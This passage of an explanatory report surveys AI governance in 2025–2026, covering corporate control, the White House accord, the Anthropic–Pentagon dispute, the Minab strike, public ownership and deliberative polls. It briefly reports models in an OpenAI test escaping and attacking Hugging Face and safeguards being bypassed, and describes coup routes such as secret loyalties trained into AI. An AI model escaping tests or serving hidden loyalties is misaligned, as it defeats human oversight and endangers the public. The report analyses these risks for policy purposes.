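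Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. KSL reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. A drug company's chief executive knows about holding back a product until trials are finished, but both members would probably need Anthropic's staff or outside testers to tell them what a model can do.

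The founders' votes protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but the company must still pay its bills. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand in October at $131 billion. The share sale added about $117 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company has years to pay, but most of the money will have to come from customers or lenders, and a long pause could deter both. Its suppliers also have reasons to want growth. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to help finance it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

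### Who can stop OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director of the company. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. On paper, this is a stronger power than Anthropic's trust has, because the committee can block a release without replacing anyone first.

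But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Directors who have approved a launch for the company are unlikely to forbid it for the Foundation. Jesse Fried told Gioino that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had chosen the current board.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a dangerous release | Managers or the board | Managers, the board or the Foundation's safety committee |
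| Who chooses the board | The trust elects most directors, and shareholders, led by the founders, elect the rest | The Foundation |
| Who could restrain those who choose | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | Not investors; Delaware and California regulate the Foundation |

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them held valuable shares in OpenAI, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back in five days. All but one of the original directors left, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start rival companies.

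Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors both endangered investors and set back their own cause. They found the same pattern at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that they would not renew its Israeli seller's licence. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the seller everything it needed to carry on permanently.

Two failures are too few to prove that guardians never work, and Fried and Reiter don't claim otherwise. Still, OpenAI's directors had full legal power to fire Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft. The directors gave little public explanation of what he had done wrong. A board with published evidence that a particular model was dangerous might persuade more of the company's staff, but no board has tried this yet.

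A veto over releases also does not prevent accidents that happen before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test, and the staff on call let the test continue after an early warning.

### The accord signed at the White House

Nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page accord with him, in which they agreed to four layers of checks. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company would:

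1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
2. empower an internal team to see that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that someone acts on them.

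The accord's wording is weak in places. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that companies "should" set up these layers, although the signatories also wrote that they "are committed to doing this". The accord is not legally binding and has no stated penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use outside evaluators, so even the auditor was not entirely new for them.

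The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A company with lax controls could pass if they worked as designed. Public companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, but the law requires those audits, and a separate board has inspected the auditors since the Enron scandal.

In early December the six companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. These dates make the promises easier to check, but there is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

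The fourth layer works only if the board is independent of the person in charge. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A committee there can write a critical report, but the person it criticises has great power over whether its members keep their seats.

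### How companies kept earlier promises

Leading AI companies made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly shown they were doing to keep them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. They may be doing more than they disclose, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures quiet, but the public has little reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

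In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team doing this work less than a year later, and former staff told Fortune that the team never got close to that amount. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Announcing the change publicly was more honest than quietly ignoring the old promise. But the old promise was meant for a time when it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped it before that time came.

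xAI was also late to publish the safety framework it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It produced a draft, but published the final version about three months after its own May 2025 deadline. That failing was minor compared with the Grok pictures, which came a few months later.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute's views may have influenced its choice of areas and experts, but that influence can't easily explain why some companies did much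 better than others.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only openness. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as where its training data came from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had made the test harder. IBM scored 95 even though it sells a great deal of software, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for xAI's score of 14.

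For *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, the nonprofit Just Capital reviewed what 1,002 of the largest companies in the United States, not only AI developers, had published by August 2026 in nine areas, including board oversight, data protection and AI's effect on jobs. Nearly half (498) had disclosed nothing in any of them.

| What the company disclosed | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 26% |
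| A policy that mentions protecting personal data | 23% |
| A policy that mentions human oversight | 14% |
| A policy on preventing harm, deception or manipulation | 10% |

Board oversight was the only disclosure from 119 companies, nearly a quarter of those that disclosed anything, and this disclosure reveals little about what the board does. Only Salesforce covered all nine areas. The review also included Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, none of which covered them all. Some areas, such as investment in local communities, have little to do with dangerous models. Publishing a policy also doesn't show that a company follows it, and a company that publishes nothing may still be careful.

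Even companies with good reputations rarely mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, which the public had ranked among its top three priorities for AI. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports that only 16 companies did so in an earlier review of 110, of which 104 had been picked for responsible business practices.

The public's distrust of the industry therefore looks reasonable. It is less fair to individual companies, because a poll about "AI companies" doesn't distinguish those graded C+ from those graded D. But even a C+ is a modest grade for a company that warns its own product could be catastrophic.

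### The case for private control

The people who build a model usually understand it best. Trump made this argument after the September lunch, telling reporters that the models were very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Fried and Reiter also accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such fast-moving technology. However, technical knowledge of a model can't settle how much risk other people should have to accept from it. The builders' knowledge also didn't prevent the summer's escapes.

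Companies can act quickly. OpenAI stopped work on its unreleased model within days of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, while Florida's request for a court order against the company went undecided for weeks. But companies can also resume work just as quickly, as OpenAI did when it restarted its hacking tests after the first repairs.

Rival companies may also restrain each other. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other". This is partly true. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards, and Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic within weeks. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* describes how businesses that relied on OpenAI's models looked for an alternative when Altman's firing threw the company into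 chaos. But rivals have much less reason to expose a fault they share, such as test environments that leak. They would also not police each other if they acted together, and at the same White House event Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one".

The best argument for private control is that a company can refuse a government, as Anthropic did when it kept its limits on military use. Such a refusal restores some of the restraint on autocrats that Amodei fears AI will remove. But it won't help much if a rival takes the job, and a company that can refuse cruel orders can also refuse sensible ones, such as an order to withdraw a dangerous model. This is a good reason to protect a company's right to refuse certain uses of its AI, but not to let companies make all the other decisions.

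### When restraint costs money

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies compete for $10 billion in profit. If both are careful or both rush, each gets $5 billion. If only one rushes, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Accidents cost a company that rushes an average of $1 billion. The table shows what one company earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
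| Company is careful | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Company rushes | $7 billion | $4 billion |

The company earns $2 billion more by rushing, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both rush and earn $4 billion each, though each would earn $5 billion if both were careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change these profits unless there is a penalty for breaking it, but a fine of more than $2 billion for rushing would make being careful more profitable for both.

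Company leaders describe their own position in much the same way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping the promise to pause, saying it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. After the White House lunch, Amodei said that everyone needed to work together to "win safely."

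Huang disagrees, saying there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." That is hard to believe given Anthropic's filing, in which the company warned investors that its mission could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance and the value of their shares. It would hardly need to warn them if safety were always profitable.

It is also convenient for a company to believe that it can't slow down alone. Real competition is less strict than the table shows, because a bank or hospital may pay more for a reliable model, and a company with a lead has room to wait. Anthropic was evidently able to wait about two months before selling a guarded successor to Mythos Preview. It might not be able to wait two years, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is due to necessity and how much to reluctance. One fair test is whether a company supports binding rules that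 would slow it down along with everyone else.

Better governance at one company wouldn't solve this. Fried and Reiter expect that if guardians at one or two firms give up a profitable opportunity for the mission, firms without guardians will rush to take it. Even if Anthropic's trust worked perfectly, it would have no power over Meta or Moonshot.

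## Control by government and public ownership

Unlike Anthropic's trust, a government can bind every company in its territory. It can regulate AI, command it, own it or build it. People who call for government control often don't say which of these they mean, though each carries different risks.

When a state regulates, legislators set rules and an agency inspects, while companies keep running their own systems. The public can vote out the legislators, and a company can take the agency to court. Regulation fails when the agency relies too much on the companies it inspects. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

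Under government control, officials run AI themselves or tell its developers what to do. In principle, voters know whom to blame for a bad order, but they may not hear about it because armies and intelligence agencies work largely in secret.

Ownership gives the public part of the profits and usually some votes at shareholders' meetings. It won't make AI safer if the fund's managers care only about the share price. A state can also build AI in public laboratories, which lets it choose what the AI is for and publish how it works. That takes a lot of money and chips, and a new government can cancel the funding.

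### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Relations were good at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person involved.

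In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), told the company's leaders that their concerns were understandable but gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

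Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential.

The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. Under Secretary Emil Michael had just described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat, but on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close". Anthropic sued five days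 later.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the case went before two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
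| Did the label fit Anthropic? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The majority in Washington held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk if it enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that a software company could receive the label merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

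The two courts interpreted different laws, so their readings are compatible, but their accounts of the government's motive conflict. Judge Rita Lin in California noted that nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The majority in Washington replied that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and kept negotiating after its articles appeared. Lin's explanation fits Hegseth's announcement better, since stopping a contractor from using Claude in its unrelated commercial work does not protect a military system.

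Lin's ruling set aside the broader measures, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Meanwhile, other parts of the government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model that is capable of hacking.

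### A company's limits and an elected government

The government's main argument is that someone the public can remove from office should decide how a country fights. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but not that it can embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. Voters never chose Anthropic's executives. If those executives can rule out surveillance, another company's executives could refuse to help defend an ally they dislike. Allowing "all lawful uses" still leaves limits, because Congress can make a use unlawful.

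Soldiers also have a practical need to know that a tool will work. Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, since no commander can wait for a company's approval while missiles are in the air. The government also feared that Anthropic might quietly train its moral views into a model before delivering it. But it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

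Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He defends the limit on fully autonomous weapons because he thinks today's models make too many mistakes to power them, though he believes such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon didn't accept.

Amodei defends the limit on surveillance by arguing that requiring uses to be "lawful" protects people poorly. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and no agency had enough people to read them all. AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which nobody could do when legislators wrote the law. Amodei also presents Anthropic as an ordinary seller that was willing to lose the contract, and he offered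 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government is right that it shouldn't have to buy a tool with limits it rejects, and Lin's ruling left it free to choose another tool. But Anthropic has the stronger argument about punishment, because a government that can cripple a company for refusing has removed the main benefit of private control.

Anthropic's refusal may still have affected the Pentagon's choice of supplier more than its conduct. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Anthropic also can't see how the military uses Claude, so it would largely have to trust the Pentagon to follow any agreed limit. An act of Congress against mass surveillance would bind every agency and supplier, and voters can remove the legislators who pass it.

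### The school at Minab

On February 28, the day after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports that the strike killed 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

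The Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its compound. A wall went up between them some time from 2013 to 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a military facility.

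The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. It used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

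People disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials said that people had fed the system outdated information. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg agreed that the information was outdated, but added that some staff had relied on Maven to flag such problems. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. None of the reporting shows that an AI system ordered the strike by itself, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

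These accounts are more compatible than "humans, not AI" suggests, because the error began with people but AI made it easier to miss. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff in earlier wars could need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but that much of this work was done in minutes before this attack. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near a target, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. If 1% of the entries in a database are badly out of date, to use an invented figure, an army that strikes 20 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every five days. At 1,000 strikes a day, it will hit about ten wrong targets daily unless its checking speeds up too.

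After the strike, Palantir gave Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and the tools have reportedly already found some anomalies. So AI could probably have helped catch the mistake if someone had used it to check the intelligence.

The harm at Minab doesn't clearly count as misuse or as autonomous harm. No one has shown that anyone meant to hit a school, and the software seems to have done roughly what its operators wanted. Anthropic's two limits wouldn't have prevented it, because the victims weren't Americans under surveillance and a strike that a person approves isn't fully autonomous. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

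State control gave the Iranian children, who were bystanders, very little protection. Hegseth's argument that elected officials should decide rests on their accountability to Americans, and the children have no vote in the United States. They can't easily sue either, because American law bars most claims against the government over combat or harm abroad. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, but its report isn't binding, and the White House dismissed the body that received it.

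American voters haven't had much of an explanation either. In March, 46 senators and more than 120 members of the House asked the Pentagon about the strike. More than 120 days later, Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings. Newsweek reported that they were still unpublished on November 26. OpenAI, for all its faults, published a technical report on the attack on Hugging Face the month after it happened.

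### Owning part of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them and fill seats on the companies' boards. The bill has not become law, though most respondents in one poll supported the idea.

Anthropic went public in November at almost $2 trillion, so half of the company would have been worth nearly $1 trillion, or a little under $3,000 for each American. The price would presumably fall if investors expected the tax. A fund could pay a yearly dividend without selling its shares, as Alaska does with its oil fund.

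Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so a public fund with half of the ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the votes unless the law overrode that arrangement. Board seats could therefore matter more than the shares, since directors see internal reports and can question managers before a release.

President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, and his administration has already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the company, largely in return for grants the government had already promised. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Such a stake may earn the public money while giving it hardly any say in how the company is run.

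OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees with Sanders in part and has long argued that the public should own some of what AI produces. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that large companies pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which would go into a fund for all adult citizens. If the fund kept every share, it would take about 27 years to own half of a company. Sanders would have the public own half immediately, while companies are still deciding how to build the most powerful systems.

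Critics of public stakes object that a government with money at risk in a company will regulate it badly. The US government already takes 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable corporate profit. If the public also owned half the company, its share of that dollar would rise to about 60 cents. Delaying a dangerous model would then also delay money for pensions or dividends. Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and health campaigners have long blamed that stake for the country's mild smoking laws.

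Defenders of public ownership can reply that a public owner, unlike a private one, has a reason to care about harm to outsiders. In the earlier example of the quick and careful tests, a public fund with half the firm's shares would gain $0.8 million from the quick test, while outsiders' expected losses would rise by $12 million. A fund that counted those losses as its own would insist on the careful test. But a fund manager whose bonus depends on returns will not count them, and a national fund may ignore losses abroad.

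The better reply is to keep the owner and the regulator separate. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety, and Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate agency. Norway's state owns most of the oil company Equinor, while a separate public agency supervises offshore safety. Separation doesn't remove the conflict, since the same cabinet oversees both, but it gives someone other than the owner the job of saying no. Sanders's fund would also need a separate regulator, because a few board directors can't do the work of inspectors.

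### Building a public model

Switzerland has tried the fourth approach. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. The developers published the model's weights and training code and documented the data so that outsiders could check or repeat the work. They left out websites that had opted out of AI training. They used text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which a company has little commercial reason to serve.

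Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers estimated that the larger one could be trained in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, using about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the 8.8 million chip-hours in the final training run would cost about $18 million. The full cost was higher because it included salaries, failed experiments and a share of a supercomputer that Switzerland had built for general scientific use. A small country can still afford this. By comparison, Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

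In the developers' own tests, the larger Apertus model was about as good as Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, at general knowledge and reasoning, but weaker at mathematics and programming. It is far behind the best models of late 2026, though this may not matter much for summarising documents or answering questions in a local language. A Swiss hospital can run Apertus on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad. The US government cut off access to Anthropic's best models in June, but it cannot do the same with Apertus.

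Apertus therefore addresses dependence and secrecy well, but it gives the Swiss public no influence over the much stronger models that might hurt them. A public laboratory that built frontier models would need hundreds or thousands of times as much money, and probably several countries to share the cost. It could also have the same accidents as OpenAI, since public ownership alone doesn't keep a model inside its test environment.

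### How AI could help a few people seize power

Every kind of state control assumes that the public can still remove the people in charge. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could make that assumption false. Their argument, like Amodei's worry about autocrats, starts from the fact that rulers need other people to cooperate.

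In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but some commanders held back from removing the lawmakers, who voted the decree down within hours. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters that a plot needs many people. If it needs 1,000 participants and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance that nobody exposes it rises to about 90%.

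Davidson and colleagues describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him personally. Somebody could hide a secret loyalty in AI systems during training, so that they seem to serve the public until they are used to take power. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than its opponents. The group might come from a government, an army or an AI company, so the argument isn't only against state control. But a government already has weapons and legal authority, so it would need the fewest extra steps.

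They propose several safeguards:

- Developers and governments should adopt rules that forbid AI to help with a coup, and should train those rules into the models.
- Independent experts should examine powerful models for secret loyalties, with security strong enough to stop anyone from tampering with them in between.
- Several institutions should have access to the strongest systems, so that a president or a chief executive never has a monopoly on them.
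- AI systems in the armed forces should follow the law instead of whoever happens to give the orders.

The third safeguard, giving parliament, the courts and rival agencies their own access, conflicts with limiting access for fear that one malicious person could kill millions. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the safeguard adds thousands of users, not a billion.

The first and last are harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's position. An order to help with a coup would be unlawful, so "all lawful uses" wouldn't cover it. But a model that can refuse unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, and it will sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake. Under the appeals court's reading, training a model to decline tasks can make its supplier a supply chain risk, even if the supplier acts in good faith. Companies that want military contracts therefore have a reason not to train models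 to refuse unlawful orders. Congress could remove that reason by specifying in law which orders a military AI must refuse.

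## Letting citizens decide

People could be bad at using powerful AI alone but reasonably good at governing it together. So even if voters can't safely hold powerful AI themselves, as the immaturity argument claims, they could still have a say in how it is used, for example by having Congress specify which orders a military AI must refuse.

### How a group differs from its members

When everybody has access to a dangerous AI, the outcome can depend on the worst person, whereas a vote by everybody on a rule depends on the person in the middle. If one person in 10 million wants to commit mass murder (the invented figure used earlier), a random panel of 319 citizens has about a 1 in 31,000 chance of including one, and that person would have only one of the 319 votes.

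Ordinary temptation also matters less when people vote. People who cheated in the die game kept the money, but someone voting on a rule against cheating gains almost nothing by voting badly.

A group can also be right more often than its members. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed this for yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. If each member is right more than half the time and members make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 319 is right about 96% of the time.

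The result also works in reverse. With *p* at 45%, the majority is right only about 4% of the time, so a large group of misinformed people does far worse than one of them picked at random. Informing the group therefore matters a great deal. Independence matters too, because adding more people won't help if one false sentence in a briefing misleads everybody. Some questions, such as how much privacy to give up for convenience, have no correct answer.

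Deciding as a group also doesn't remove a bias that every member shares. If Persson and Savulescu are right that people care too little about foreigners and future generations, 319 Americans probably do too. Group decisions protect well against the rare killer, but only partly against the average person's moral failings.

### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think now, even if they have never considered the question. A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, tries to find out what they would think if they had. It goes roughly like this:

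1. Researchers recruit a representative sample and a separate control group, and both fill in a questionnaire.
2. The participants get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and choose questions for experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
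5. The participants and the control group fill in the questionnaire again.

Participants don't have to agree or change their minds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), reporting on a 2023 forum about chatbots, counts unchanged opinions as considered judgments too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable, although some people may have kept their opinions because they weren't listening.

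### AI glasses and AI agents

In November 2025 Fishkin's lab at Stanford ran a deliberative poll with Meta on AI glasses. The glasses are a good topic for a public panel because they can monitor and record whatever is around the wearer, including bystanders. The 319 American participants met by video on a platform that used AI to manage the speaking queue, encourage quiet people to talk and step in when someone was rude. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports their answers before and after the discussions.

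| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always watch and decide for themselves what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| The user controls when they watch and record | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| No rules for using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
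| People decide for themselves in public, following social norms | 59.2% | 67.9% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% |

In the last two rows, support rose by about as much as the share answering "don't know" fell, and the average rating hardly moved, so many of those people had probably just formed an opinion rather than changed their minds. Support for having no rules fell, and opposition rose by 16.6 points, about twice the drop in "don't know" answers, so newly formed opinions can't explain all of that rise. Some participants did consider bystanders, objecting that constant recording disrespects people who may not want to appear in it.

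Participants also learned about AI. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a chatbot's "hallucination" is rose from 38% to 55%. They learned less about how the technology works. Only 47% could say how AI models learn, up from 40%, and 13% knew what kind of data language models use, up from 12%. Like jurors weighing DNA evidence, participants can consider questions about AI without this technical knowledge, but they rely heavily on the experts who explain the technology to them.

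The report compares the control group with the participants before the event but doesn't give the control group's later answers, so readers can't tell how much opinion would have shifted anyway, for example because of that month's news.

A second forum that November brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal helped organise it. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before finalising anything.

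### A chatbot trained on the public's rules

Both forums produced advice, but a 2023 experiment trained a model on what the public wanted. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data. Participants contributed 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed proposals that were duplicate, nonsensical, abusive or irrelevant, which left 275.

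Software then sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group agreed but only half of the smaller group did, the score was 0.5, well below the cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the list Anthropic was using for its own models.

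The researchers merged similar statements from the public and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training then makes such answers more likely. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

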